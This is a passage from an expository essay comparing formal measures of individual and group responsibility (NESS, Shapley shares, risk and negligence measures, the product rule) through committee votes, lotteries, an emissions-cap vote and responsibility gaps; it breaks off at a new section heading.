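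The measures also depend on luck in another way. Suppose someone is drowning, and each time a passer-by hesitates there is only a 10% chance that they can still help. A passer-by who hesitates once has a degree of 0.9 on all four graded measures, whether the stranger drowns or the passer-by gets a second chance and uses it. Hiller and Heitzig defend this because the rescuer who hesitated did risk the stranger's life, though they note that the parable of the lost son suggests a kinder view of people who do the right thing late. But a passer-by who happens to get a second and a third chance, and misses both, has a degree of 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8.

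The degree can exceed 1 because the formula adds up the choices. Hiller and colleagues later replaced the sum with a rule that keeps the degree between 0 and 1. Under either rule, a passer-by who hesitates and gets no further chance has a lower degree than one who gets more chances and wastes them. The first might well have wasted more chances too, and got none only because of luck.

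## What the measures say under different voting rules

A supporter of U in the committee's 4–1 vote has a backward degree from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. The values differ because each measure is designed for a different question. The table assumes a secret ballot.

| Measure | Each supporter | Dissenter | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | no | no | Would U have lost without this vote? |
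| NESS test | yes | no | Was the vote a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough for U? |
| Degree 1/(*k* + 1) | 1/2 | 0 | How close was the vote to being pivotal? |
| Share *β* | 1/4 | 0 | What share of all the causal contributions did this member make? |
| Recursive Measure | 3/4 | 0 | How effective was the vote, if a superfluous vote counts for something? |
| Causal share | 1/4 | 0 | Given the other votes, how much of the power to change the result did this member have? |
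| Strategic share | 1/5 | 1/5 | Given what people knew, how much of the power to rule U out did this member have? |
| Strict causation | 0 | 0 | Did the vote make U certain? |
| Best case | 0 | 0 | Did the vote raise the risk that remains if everyone else votes well? |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | Did the vote raise the lowest risk the member could be sure of not exceeding? |
| Risk | 1 | 0 | Could the vote have been pivotal, for all the member knew? |
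| Negligence | 1 | 0 | Was there a less risky way to vote? |

No single switch would have defeated U, so no vote passes the but-for test. Any three of the four votes for U were enough, and each vote was necessary in three of these trios, so it is a NESS cause with a quarter of the total count. Each vote would have been pivotal if one other supporter had switched, so it scores 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's formula and 3/4 under the Recursive Measure.

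Baier and colleagues base the causal share on the groups that could have changed the result, given how everyone else voted. Any two of the four supporters could have done so. If the supporters join a group in random order, the second completes such a pair, and each supporter is equally likely to be second.

The last five rows show Heitzig and Hiller's measures. Whatever the supporter does, U loses if the other four all vote for A and wins if they all vote for U, so the best-case and worst-case measures both give 0. But the other four might split 2–2, in which case the supporter's vote decides the result, so voting for U has a risk of 1. Negligence subtracts the risk of voting for A, which is 0, so it is also 1.

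As with the broken window, the member's scores of 0 for strict causation and the best case depend on placing the member first in the decision tree. If the tree lists the votes one after another, the third supporter makes U certain and gets 1 under both measures. A modeller could therefore give any of the four the full degree by choosing the order.

### Why the dissenter has a strategic share

The strategic share is the only measure in the table that gives the dissenter any responsibility. In a secret ballot, nobody learns anything about the other votes, so the strategically responsible coalitions are the ten trios that could have guaranteed U's defeat in advance, including those that contain the dissenter. When members join one at a time, the third to join completes a trio, and each of the five members is third in one fifth of the orders.

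In an open roll call, the dissenter's share depends on when they vote. If the dissenter votes first, everybody knows that A has one vote, so any two of the others can guarantee that U loses. The dissenter is no longer needed, so their share falls to 0 and each supporter's rises to 1/4. If the dissenter votes last, the responsible coalitions are the ten trios again, and the dissenter's share returns to 1/5, even though U had already won before they voted.

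It would be absurd to blame someone more for voting against U last instead of first. But Baier and colleagues relate strategic responsibility to *capacity*, and only causal responsibility to being a cause. On that reading, 1/5 means that the dissenter was one of five people who could have helped guarantee U's defeat, whether or not they did their part.

### When the margin matters

Only some of the measures change with the size of the majority. These are the values for each supporter:

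| Measure | U wins 3–2 | U wins 4–1 | U wins 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1/(*k* + 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Recursive Measure | 1 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share *β*, causal share | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Strategic share | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Strict causation, best case, worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk, negligence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the risk and negligence measures, a supporter has a degree of 1 even if U loses 2–3. Heitzig and Hiller point out that this conflicts with the common idea that responsibility should rise smoothly with the number of votes a group casts for U. In a two-option majority vote, all their measures give individuals and groups a degree of either 0 or 1, and the votes of outsiders never affect the degree. Strict causation, the best case and the worst case all give 0 to each supporter but 1 to any three supporters as a group, because three votes are a majority.

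The values in a column also have no common unit. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that Chockler and Halpern's degree does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1. For example, a supporter's 1/2 in the 4–1 vote does not represent a 50% chance.

The same work describes an election with two voters, one controlling a block of 8 votes and the other a block of 3. If both back the winner, the large block alone decides the result, and the small one could never have changed it. All the measures give the first voter 1 and the second 0. The measures differ only when several people share the power to decide, as in the committee.

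### Values before the vote

Before the vote, all five members have the same forward value under any given measure:

| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed prevention | 0 | Can this member rule U out alone? |
| Best case, worst case | 0 | Can one vote alone change the risk in the best or the worst case? |
| Shapley share | 1/5 | How much of the power to rule U out does this member have? |
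| Structural degree | 1/3 | How much of a minimal preventing coalition is this member? |
| Penrose–Banzhaf value | 3/8 | How likely is this vote to be pivotal if the others toss coins? |
| Influence, negligence | 1 | Is there any situation in which this vote decides? |

The 3/8 and the 1/5 both come from the six cases in which the other four players split evenly. As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains, the Banzhaf and Shapley values add up the same terms and differ only in how they weight them. For five players, the Banzhaf value weights each case by 1/16, for a total of 6/16. The Shapley value weights each case by 2! × 2!/5!, or 1/30, for a total of 6/30.

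In larger groups, the Penrose–Banzhaf value and the Shapley share both shrink towards 0, while each voter's influence stays at 1. A campaigner might quote the influence to urge people to vote against U, but couldn't use it to decide which voters to visit first.

### Deciding by lot

Majority voting suits the measures that give only 0 or 1, because a single vote either changes the outcome or has no effect on it. Under the *random dictator* rule, somebody draws one ballot at random and the option on it wins. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) calls this rule *random ballot*. Few groups use it, but theorists often use it as a benchmark.

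With four of five ballots for U, the probability of U is 0.8. Each vote for U added 0.2 to it, however the others voted, so the best-case, worst-case, risk and negligence measures all give each supporter a degree of 1/5. The four supporters together have a degree of 4/5. The individual degrees add up to the group's degree, which equals the actual probability of the harm. This was not the case under majority rule.

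Suppose the ballot drawn is one of the four for U. Measures that take account of the draw now separate people who voted alike:

| Measure | Supporter whose ballot was drawn | Each other supporter | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | yes | no | no |
| Degree 1/(*k* + 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal share | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic share | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Strict causation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heitzig and Hiller's other measures | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

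The 1/2 depends on a causal model in which the draw could have gone differently, because one change to the draw would have made each of those votes pivotal. Baier and colleagues get the same pattern of shares for the ten marksmen with one live rifle. The marksmen can rule out the prisoner's death only if all ten act together, so each has a forward share of 1/10 and a strategic share of 1/10, but the one with the live bullet has the whole causal share.

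Strict causation fails here because, unless all five people vote for U, U is not certain until the ballot is drawn. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that such measures distinguish too little to be useful when chance plays a large part. They also sketch a version of the NESS test that counts only people's decisions, but it has the same problem, because four votes for U are not sufficient when the fifth ballot might be drawn.

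Whether the supporter whose ballot was drawn is more responsible than the other three depends on what the number is used for. All four did the same thing with the same knowledge, so it is hard to see why one should bear more blame. But only the drawn ballot became the decision, so a number meant to show whose vote that was should be higher for that supporter.

The forward values are unusually close under this rule. A member's ballot has a 1/5 chance of being drawn, and Heitzig and Hiller's four forward measures and the Shapley share all equal 1/5. In an electorate of a million, they would all be one in a million. A voter's influence under majority rule would still be 1, so changing the rule can reduce a person's forward responsibility almost to nothing.

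Groups might sometimes accept such rules. In Heitzig's 2024 simulations, voting methods with an element of chance produced about as much total welfare as common methods. For dividing money in an accompanying experiment, a sizable fraction of participants preferred such a method to ordinary plurality voting. People who knew they were in the majority strongly preferred majority rule.

### More than one acceptable option

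Suppose the committee can also choose option B, which is as acceptable as A. Members vote for one option or abstain, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Four members vote for U, one votes for A, and nobody votes for B.

The risk measure now assigns the dissenter a degree of 1/2. For all the dissenter knew, the other four might have split 2–2 between U and B. In that case, voting for B would have defeated U, while voting for A leaves a tie that U wins with probability 1/2. Voting for B or abstaining carries the same risk, and voting for U still carries a risk of 1. The negligence measure subtracts the unavoidable risk of 1/2, so the dissenter gets 0 and each supporter only 1/2.

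Setting ties aside, Heitzig and Hiller get a more extreme result for larger minorities, such as three members of a committee of nine treated as one group. If all three vote for A, the other six might cast four votes for U and two for B. U then wins with four votes, though the three could have elected B with five. The same problem arises with A and B swapped, and splitting their votes or abstaining does not help either. The group's risk is therefore 1 whatever it does, and because no choice lowers that risk, its negligence is always 0.

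The risk measure thus assigns blame to small minorities for not knowing which acceptable option would turn out strongest. Heitzig and Hiller call this a major problem. They think the negligence measure allows for the possible excuse that any other vote might also have helped U.

That excuse is good for people who voted for A or B. But the negligence measure also gives 0 to the group of three if they all vote for *U*, and for them the excuse is bad. Moving a vote from U to A can't help U, however the others vote, so even if the three didn't know the best way to vote, they knew that A was a better choice than U. The measure still gives them 0 because it compares only the largest risk of each choice, and here those are all equal. This case contradicts Heitzig and Hiller's claim that the measure treats a choice as negligent whenever some other choice is never worse and sometimes better.

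*Approval voting* removes the excuse. Each member may approve any number of options, and the option with the most approvals wins. Approving everything except U is now at least as good as any other ballot in every scenario. For one member of the committee of five, the two rules compare as follows:

| Ballot | One vote each: risk | One vote each: negligence | Approval voting: risk and negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
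| U only | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A and B | not possible | not possible | 0 |
| Abstention | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |

Abstaining is now worse than approving A alone. If the other four voters give U two approvals and A and B one each, U is certain to win if the fifth abstains, but has only a 1/3 chance, in a three-way tie, if the fifth approves both A and B. Someone who approves only A has a negligence of 1/2, since they could also have approved B without making U more likely to win. The group of three in the committee of nine likewise has a degree of 1 if it approves only A, although Heitzig and Hiller's formula for approval voting gives 0. Whether this is fair depends on how much a member is allowed to care about the choice between A and B. A member who much prefers A has a reason not to approve B, but the only reason included in the measures is avoiding U.

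### Consensus or a lottery

In *Some chance for consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2010) introduced a rule in which each voter names a consensus option and a fall-back option. If everyone names the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the fall-back option on a randomly drawn ballot wins. The rule is meant to give every group effective power in proportion to its size, whereas majority rule gives a bare majority all the power.

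In a committee of five with options U, A and B, one member's ballot has these values:

| Fall-back | Consensus | Best case | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | U | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| U | A | 0 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| A | A | 0 | 0 | 4/5 | 0 |

The second row shows how lenient the best-case measure is. A member who names A as the consensus and U as the fall-back gets 0, because everyone else might have named A too. The member gets 0 even if the consensus fails and their own ballot then elects U.

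The 4/5 in the last row looks harsh for someone who named A twice. The value is this high because the other four might all have named B as the consensus and U as their fall-back. In that case, naming B too would have ruled U out, whereas naming A leaves U with a four in five chance. If there were only one acceptable option, the voter would know which consensus to name, and the risk of this ballot would be 0. As before, the risk measure assigns people responsibility for failing to guess where others would agree, and the negligence measure removes it.

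### Polls, amendments and runoffs

In Heitzig and Hiller's account, an opinion poll before the vote does not change anyone's degree of responsibility, even though it can help voters find out where others would agree. Their measures ignore beliefs about how others will vote, so every supporter still has a degree of 1 even when a poll forecasts a landslide for U. They apply the same reasoning to any other talk that does not bind the voters.

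This is attractive as a reply to supporters who say that U was going to win anyway, but less so when there are several acceptable options. If a poll showed A far ahead of B, U's opponents would know to vote for A, and someone who ignored the poll and voted for B would seem careless. Under the measures, that person is as responsible as if there had been no poll. Heitzig and Hiller also write that voters who could coordinate but don't are more responsible. That is consistent with disregarding the poll only if coordinating means learning how others *will* vote, not just how they say they will.

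Heitzig and Hiller list everyone's forward responsibility during the poll as 0, but their formula for influence gives 1, because it covers everything a person can still do, including casting the vote later. They also assume in effect that nobody reacts to the published figures, but their definition of a scenario allows other people's votes to depend on what they have seen. In one scenario, one more answer for U starts a rush to join the winning side, and in another, one more answer for A spurs U's supporters to turn out. Either answer might therefore let U win, so both have a risk of 1 and a negligence of 0.

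Binding votes in several rounds, by contrast, can raise a member's total responsibility above 1. Suppose the committee first chooses between U and an amended, acceptable version A. If U wins, a second round decides between U and another acceptable option, B. The chair announces only which option won each round. A member who votes for U in the first round takes a full risk, because the others might split 2–2 and then support U in the second round. Voting for U again is another full risk, because the others might split 2–2 in that round. Heitzig and Hiller add up the values of a person's choices, so the member's total is 2.

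Of Heitzig and Hiller's backward measures, only the risk and negligence measures can exceed 1 here, and only for groups smaller than half the committee. Heitzig and Hiller write that all of them can, but recalculating the measures gives the narrower result, which agrees with the paper's table of results. A majority that votes for U in the first round can still stop U in the second, so the majority has not yet risked anything.

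Passing up two chances to stop U may be worse than passing up one. But the chair could raise the total from 2 to 3 by scheduling another amendment, even if nobody became more determined to adopt U. Hiller and colleagues later replaced the sum with 1 minus the product of (1 − value) over all the choices, so two values of 1 give 1. The chair can then no longer inflate the total, but failing twice counts the same as failing once.

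A *runoff* brings back the problem of choosing among acceptable options. In the first round, members vote for U, A or B, and an option with more than half the votes wins at once. If no option has a majority and U does not come last, U faces the stronger of the other two in a second round. Suppose the other four members cast two votes for U and one each for A and B. The fifth member's vote for A or B then decides which of them faces U. If the others would choose U over A but B over U, voting for A lets U win, and in the reverse case voting for B does.

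Every first-round vote therefore has a risk of 1 and a negligence of 0. Heitzig and Hiller conclude instead that a group can avoid the first-round risk by giving U no votes. Their calculation assumes that U gets the same support in the second round whichever option it faces, but real voters may not behave that way.

### Voting on an emissions cap

In all the ballots so far, voters name options. Heitzig and Hiller also consider a vote on a number, inspired by the economist Martin Weitzman's idea of a World Climate Assembly. Each country proposes a cap on global greenhouse gas emissions, and the *median* proposal, the middle one when sorted by size, takes effect. The harm is that some part of the climate system passes a tipping point. The probability of this rises with the cap, from 0 at a low level to 1 at a high one.

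Suppose a country proposes a cap without knowing what the others will propose. Half of the other countries might propose a perfectly safe cap and the other half one that makes tipping certain. The country's own proposal would then be the median and determine the probability of tipping. If it had proposed the safe cap instead, that probability would have been 0. No other scenario produces a larger difference, so the country's risk is the probability of tipping at the cap it proposed. Proposing the safe cap carries no risk, so the country's negligence equals its risk.

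The following example has five countries and an invented probability curve, with caps in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The median cap is 800, so the actual probability of tipping is 0.3.

| Country | Proposed cap | Invented probability of tipping at that cap | Degree of risk and negligence | Actual reduction in probability if the country had proposed 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
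| 2 | 600 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 800 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last column shows what each country could have changed, given the other proposals. If country 3, 4 or 5 alone had proposed 400, the median would have fallen to 600 and the probability to 0.1. By this measure, countries 3, 4 and 5 are equal, and countries 1 and 2 made no difference. The risk measure ranks all five by what they proposed. Country 5 has a degree of 1 for a danger whose probability is 0.3, and country 2 has a positive degree although it proposed a lower cap than the one adopted.

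Strict causation and the best-case and worst-case measures all give a single country 0, because no country can fix or limit the cap alone. Countries 3, 4 and 5 can do so together because they are a majority. Their best-case degree is 0.3, since the cap cannot fall below 800 once they have voted, even if the others propose the lowest possible caps. Their worst-case degree is 1, because two more proposals of 1,200 would have made 1,200 the median.

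Of the voting rules that Heitzig and Hiller study, this one gives the risk measure the most sensible range of values for single voters. A country's degree is low if it proposes a slightly risky cap and high if it proposes a reckless one, a difference that a choice between U and A cannot show. However, the values are only as accurate as the curve. Heitzig and Hiller use the best estimate available when the countries vote, so a country that relied on it does not become more responsible if scientists later find that the climate is more fragile. The calculation also leaves out each country's own emissions, so a small country with hardly any industry would have a degree of 1 for proposing 1,200, just as the world's largest emitter would.

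## How individual contributions add up to a group's responsibility

People often express a country's responsibility for climate change as its share of past emissions. These shares add up, so if one country produced 10% of the emissions and another 5%, together they produced 15%. Heitzig and Hiller point out that shares of population or economic output, which some authors use to decide how much each country should do in future, add up in the same way.

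Most measures of responsibility for a vote behave differently. The table, again for a five-member committee, compares the sum of the members' values with the value that Heitzig and Hiller's formulas give the group when it is treated as one agent who fills in all its members' ballots.

| Group | Voting rule and measure | Sum of members' values | Group's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four supporters of U | majority, best case | 0 | 1 |
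| Four supporters of U | one ballot drawn at random, risk | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Four supporters of U | majority, risk | 4 | 1 |
| One supporter of U, three opponents | majority, risk | 1 | 0 |

A measure is *additive* if the value it assigns to two separate groups combined always equals the sum of their values. Only the random draw is additive. Under majority rule, the best-case measure assigns the four supporters as a group more than the sum of their individual values, because together they can guarantee a result that none of them can guarantee alone. For the same reason, it gives a single walker no credit for freeing the trapped jogger but gives any two walkers full credit. The risk measure assigns the supporters as a group less than the sum of their individual values, because each of them alone took the full risk.

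### For and against a fixed total

Individual responsibility must be additive when there is something to divide, such as a clean-up bill or an allowance of future emissions. Shapley values are suitable because they always add up to the given total. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, they also always assign zero to an agent who contributed nothing.

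Blame is harder to add up across people. Two people who shoot a third may each seem more than half as responsible as a lone killer, an intuition that Heitzig and Hiller connect with the legal theory of complicity. If so, their degrees of responsibility add up to more than the lone killer's. We must then either accept that the pair is more than 100% responsible for a single death or give up the assumption that a group's responsibility is the sum of its members'.

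Giving it up seems better. The first shooter's degree of responsibility depends on what that person did, knew and intended, and on how the shot was connected to the death.

The second shooter's presence could justify giving the first a lower degree of responsibility, since the victim would now have died even without the first shot. But it doesn't justify a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern's measure lowers the first shooter's degree for this reason without having a fixed total.

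A group and one of its members can also both be fully responsible for the same harm. Heitzig and Hiller discuss a group that orders a member to do something harmful. The member would not do it without the order, but is free to refuse. If the member obeys, only the member is responsible under strict causation and the best-case measure, because the order alone did not guarantee the harm. The group is also responsible under the worst-case, risk and negligence measures. This second result fits the usual view that obeying an order does not reduce the responsibility of the people who gave it.

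### How the law separates the two questions

Suppose a court holds the four supporters of U liable for polluting the river, and cleaning it costs €100,000. In many legal systems, wrongdoers who cause a single harm together are *jointly and severally* liable. The people living downstream can then demand the whole €100,000 from any one of the four, though they can't collect more than that in total. A supporter who pays the whole bill can demand *contribution* from the other three. If the court divides the bill equally, each owes the payer €25,000.

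Each supporter is therefore liable to the victims for the whole harm, and the supporters divide that liability among themselves in shares that add up to 1. A measure such as Braham and van Hees's could help set those shares without implying that each supporter wronged the victims only a quarter as much as a lone polluter would have. In practice, courts also consider how badly each person behaved.

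The distinction matters most when somebody can't pay. If one supporter is bankrupt, joint and several liability leaves the other three to cover the missing €25,000. If each were liable only for their own share, the victims would bear that loss. Critics object that joint and several liability can make a defendant with 5% of the fault pay nearly everything, and many American states have limited it.

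Criminal law is better evidence than civil liability that each member of a group can be fully to blame for what they did together. Two people who commit a murder together are each guilty of murder, and the judge does not split one sentence between them. Making each wrongdoer liable for all the damages doesn't prove that each is fully to blame, because the need to protect victims when a wrongdoer is bankrupt is enough to justify that rule.

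### Combining several decisions

If a group's degree of responsibility need not be the sum of its members' degrees, we need another way to calculate it. Hiller and colleagues first assign a value between 0 and 1, such as the degree of risk or negligence, to each decision that a member made on the way to the outcome. An *aggregation function* then combines these values into one value for the group. The same function combines the values of a single person's decisions, since a single person counts as a group of one.

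The value assigned to a decision can depend on which group is being assessed. In one of the paper's examples, two programs in a computer system can each run a resource-intensive test, and a failure goes unnoticed if neither does. Neither program knows what the other has done. Assessed alone, a program that skips the test has a risk of 1, because the other might skip it too. Assessed as part of the pair, the program listed first in the decision tree has a risk of 0 if it skips the test, because its partner could still run it. If the partner then skips it too, the formula gives the partner a risk of 1, although the paper's table gives 0 for both. These values are steps in calculating the pair's responsibility, so they are not fair shares of it.

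Hiller and colleagues compare four ways to combine the values. Three are the sum, the average and the maximum. The fourth, which they call the modified product, is

1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ),

where *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the values of the decisions.

The test case is the operator of a large machine that has given a warning. The operator can repair the machine or keep using it, which carries a 90% chance of irreversible damage. If the machine survives, the operator faces the same choice again, until the last chance to repair it. Suppose the operator ignores the warning twice, the machine survives both times, and the operator then repairs it. The three decisions have the values 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The table shows the results for this case and three others.

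| Values | Sum | Average | Maximum | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 1, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.59 |

The sum can exceed 1. The average can fall when somebody does another wrong. For example, it falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when a minor wrong follows a serious one. A group could also lower its average by recruiting members who do nothing. The operator's second act of neglect doesn't change the maximum.

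Under the product rule, each decision adds its fraction of the gap between the current degree and 1. The operator's first neglect brings the degree to 0.9, and the second adds 90% of the remaining 0.1, or 0.09. The repair neither raises nor lowers the degree. If the operator also ignored the last chance, which would make the damage certain, the degree would be 1.

The machine example suggests that a second act of neglect should add to a person's degree of responsibility. One might object that the degree should stay the same when someone repeats an equally bad act, as it does under the average and the maximum, but no function can have this property and also rise with every further wrong.

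### Why the axioms lead to the product rule

Hiller and colleagues prove that the product rule is the only aggregation function that satisfies four axioms:

1. *Linearity*: if all values but one stay fixed, the group's value changes in a straight line with the remaining one.
2. *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who made which decision, or in what order.
3. *Neutral zero*: adding a decision with value 0 changes nothing.
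4. *Decisive one*: if any decision has value 1, the group's value is 1.

By definition, an aggregation function returns a value between 0 and 1, never decreases when one of its inputs increases, and returns a single input unchanged.

Two decisions are enough to show the idea of the proof. Hold *r*₂ fixed and vary *r*₁. By linearity, the result is a straight line, and two points determine a straight line. At *r*₁ = 0, the group's value must be *r*₂, because a decision with value 0 changes nothing. At *r*₁ = 1, it must be 1. The line through these points is

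*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₂) × *r*₁ = 1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂),

which is the product rule. To add a third decision, one treats the result for the first two as a single value and repeats the argument, and so on for any number. The argument never uses anonymity, so the other three axioms already determine the formula.

Under anonymity, an act of neglect from ten years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. Hiller and colleagues suggest studying functions that give recent decisions more weight.

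### Testing the rule on a random ballot

When the committee draws one ballot at random, each vote for U has a value of 0.2. The product rule then gives the four supporters 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59, which is strange because Heitzig and Hiller get 0.8 when they assess the group directly.

The contrast is greater if all five members vote for U. U is then certain to win whichever ballot comes up, yet the product rule gives the whole committee a degree of only 0.67. For a very large electorate that votes unanimously for U, it would be about 0.63. The degree also depends on how one describes the act. Somebody who controlled four of the five ballots would have a degree of 0.8 for handing them in together and 0.59 for handing them in one by one.

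The problem comes from the linearity axiom. A *capped sum*, which adds the values and stops at 1, correctly gives 0.8 for the four supporters and 1 for a unanimous committee. It satisfies the other three axioms and fails linearity only because it stops increasing when it reaches 1. Hiller and colleagues concede that one might reject linearity as very strong and rather technical. They reply that the product rule still satisfies more of their axioms than the other functions they suggest, but those functions do not include the capped sum.

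But the capped sum also has a problem in the machine example, because it gives the operator a degree of 1 after the second neglect, even though the machine survived and the operator then repaired it. Ignoring the last chance as well would not have raised the degree any further.

Each rule suits a different kind of chance. The product rule is the standard formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. It fits the machine, since an operator who plans to ignore two warnings runs a total risk of 0.99. The committee draws only one ballot, so the ballots are not independent and their probabilities add.

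Now suppose that each member who votes for U must spin a wheel, with a 0.2 probability that U is adopted, before the next member votes. Four votes for U again have a value of 0.2 each, but their total risk is 0.59. The same four values should therefore give a group responsibility of 0.8 with the ballots and 0.59 with the wheels, so no function of the values alone can be correct in both cases. A group's responsibility also depends on how the effects of its members' decisions combine.

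### Two cars that must choose the same side

As the example of warming or cooling the Earth illustrated, no measure of responsibility can meet three conditions at once: equal treatment of situations that the agent can't distinguish, no blame for the right act, and full blame for the wrong one. Hiller and colleagues prove this with two self-driving cars approaching each other on a two-lane street. The cars crash unless both move to their own right or both move to their own left. Moving right is therefore the correct act for the second car only if the first car also moves right, but the second car can't tell whether it will.

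The conflict carries over to responsibility for outcomes. If we insist on full blame for the wrong act and on equal treatment, moving right and moving left must both have the value 1. The second car then bears full responsibility whatever it does, even if the cars pass safely. If everyone must have some way to avoid responsibility, we have to give up one of the other two demands.

Hiller and colleagues state a second conflict among three demands: that people are treated equally, that everyone has a way to avoid responsibility, and that somebody is responsible for every avoidable harm. Their proof uses the climate example, but this example does not establish the result as stated because their wording of the third demand excludes cases that contain an ambiguity.

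They end by recommending two group measures that both keep equal treatment. One applies the product rule to each decision's risk, and the other to each decision's negligence.

| | Product rule with risk | Product rule with negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Full blame for the wrong act | yes | not always |
| No blame for the right act | not always | yes |
| Somebody is responsible for every avoidable harm | yes | no |
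| Everyone has a way to avoid responsibility | no | yes |
| Second car, after a crash | 1 | 0 |
| Second car, after passing safely | 1 | 0 |

For the machine operator, both measures give 0.99, because repairing the machine carries no risk, so there is nothing to subtract. The choice between them matters only when every option is risky. A regulator who wants someone to be held responsible for every crash might prefer the version with risk, but the version with negligence is fairer to people who had no safe option.

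Neither car is negligent on its own, so the product rule and every other function in the comparison give the pair a negligence of 0. Heitzig and Hiller's approach instead gives the pair a negligence of 1, as it does for the two friends who fail to meet. Combining the members' individual failures therefore cannot always reveal a group's failure.

### When a group scores less than its member

The reverse can also happen, as the case of one supporter and three opponents shows. Under majority rule, Heitzig and Hiller's risk measure gives a group of *m* members, of whom *u* vote for U, a degree of 1 if

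*u* > max(*m* − *N*/2, 0),

where *N* is the number of voters. Otherwise the degree is 0. In a committee of five, a single supporter has *m* = 1 and *u* = 1, which gives 1. If we add three members who vote for A, then *m* = 4 and *u* must exceed 1.5. Since *u* is still 1, the group's degree is 0.

The supporter of U took a risk because the other four voters might have split evenly. The group of four took no risk because its three votes for A were enough to defeat U. In a majority vote, a group that includes a supporter of U has a degree of 0 only if its other members' votes were enough to defeat U, so its degree is never 0 when U has won.

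When chance is involved, a group can have a lower degree of responsibility than one of its members, even when the harm occurs. For example, the robber has a higher degree than the robber and the doctor together, even if the victim dies despite proper treatment.

If calling a group responsible means that somebody in it is responsible, this result is wrong, because adding members can't lower the group's degree of responsibility. The result makes sense if we mean instead that the group as a whole handled the matter badly. For example, a board that votes down a harmful proposal has handled it well, even though the director who supported the proposal acted badly.

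The 0 for the group of four also depends on treating the group as one agent. If we instead value each of the four secret ballots separately, as Hiller and colleagues do, the group's degree is 0 or 1 depending on where the tree lists the supporter, even though the order has no meaning in a secret ballot. If the supporter is listed first, the vote for U has a risk of 0 as part of the group, because the other three can still defeat U. If the supporter is listed last, the risk is 1, because for all the supporter knows, two of the other three have voted for U.

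### Assigning what is left over

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on groups of people and AI agents, returns to a fixed total by requiring the degrees of responsibility for each type of outcome to add up to 1. It presents a theorem that, beyond a certain boundary, no way of assigning responsibility in such a group can meet all the paper's axioms. Requiring the degrees to reach at least some smaller total moves the boundary but doesn't remove it. Nobody is then responsible for the remainder, and how large a remainder to accept is a normative question that mathematics can't settle.

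*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning the remainder to institutions. The paper considers harms that arise when an AI agent combines components from several companies, each of which passed its own safety check. Each company's share is proportional to how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm, provided that a reasonably informed company in its position could have foreseen it. Institutions bear the difference between the companies' combined share and 1 if they had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through standards, monitoring or compensation schemes, but did not.

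This gives regulators a reason to prepare for harms that no single company designed, but the proposal does not determine each party's share of responsibility. Suppose two companies raised the probability of a foreseeable harm by 0.3 and 0.1. Their shares could be 0.75 and 0.25, leaving nothing for institutions, or 0.3 and 0.1, leaving 0.6 for institutions. In both cases, the companies' shares are proportional to how much each raised the probability, and all the shares add up to 1. It is also unclear who bears the remainder if the institutions did everything they could.

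Overdetermination causes a more serious problem. Hu and colleagues measure each party's contribution by comparing what happened with what would have happened without that party's decisions. By this measure, each of the four supporters in the committee's 4–1 vote contributed 0, because U would still have won without that person's vote. Their rule that nobody may escape responsibility for a foreseeable contribution does not help, since it covers only contributions above 0. All responsibility for U would then fall on whatever institution oversees the committee, and none on the four people who voted for U.

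## Outcomes for which no voter, or more than one, is responsible

If only pivotal votes count, the committee's 4–1 vote brought about a harm for which no member is responsible. Such outcomes make up a *responsibility gap*, also called a responsibility void. In the opposite case, *diffusion of responsibility*, two or more people are each individually responsible for the same outcome. (Philosophers also speak of a responsibility gap when whoever acted, such as a small child or an AI system, is not a moral agent at all. That is a separate problem.)

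*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* illustrates diffusion with two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both release their waste. Both factories release it, and the fish die. Both are responsible under guaranteed prevention, because each could have saved the fish by holding back its waste, whatever the other did.

Now suppose that one factory's waste is enough to kill the fish. If both pollute, neither is responsible under guaranteed prevention, because neither could have guaranteed that the fish survived. The factories act as they did before, but because the river is easier to poison, the case changes from diffusion to a gap. Under the NESS test, both factories are causes in both versions. Similarly, the 4–1 vote leaves a gap under guaranteed prevention and the but-for test, but it is a case of diffusion among the four supporters if every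 NESS cause is responsible.

If both factories are fully responsible, neither can defend itself by blaming the other, though people worry about diffusion because each can try. Diffusion may still make it harder to get anyone to act, but that is a question about how people behave in groups. A gap is the more serious problem for a theory of responsibility, because then nobody is responsible for the outcome.

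### A decision that every member opposed

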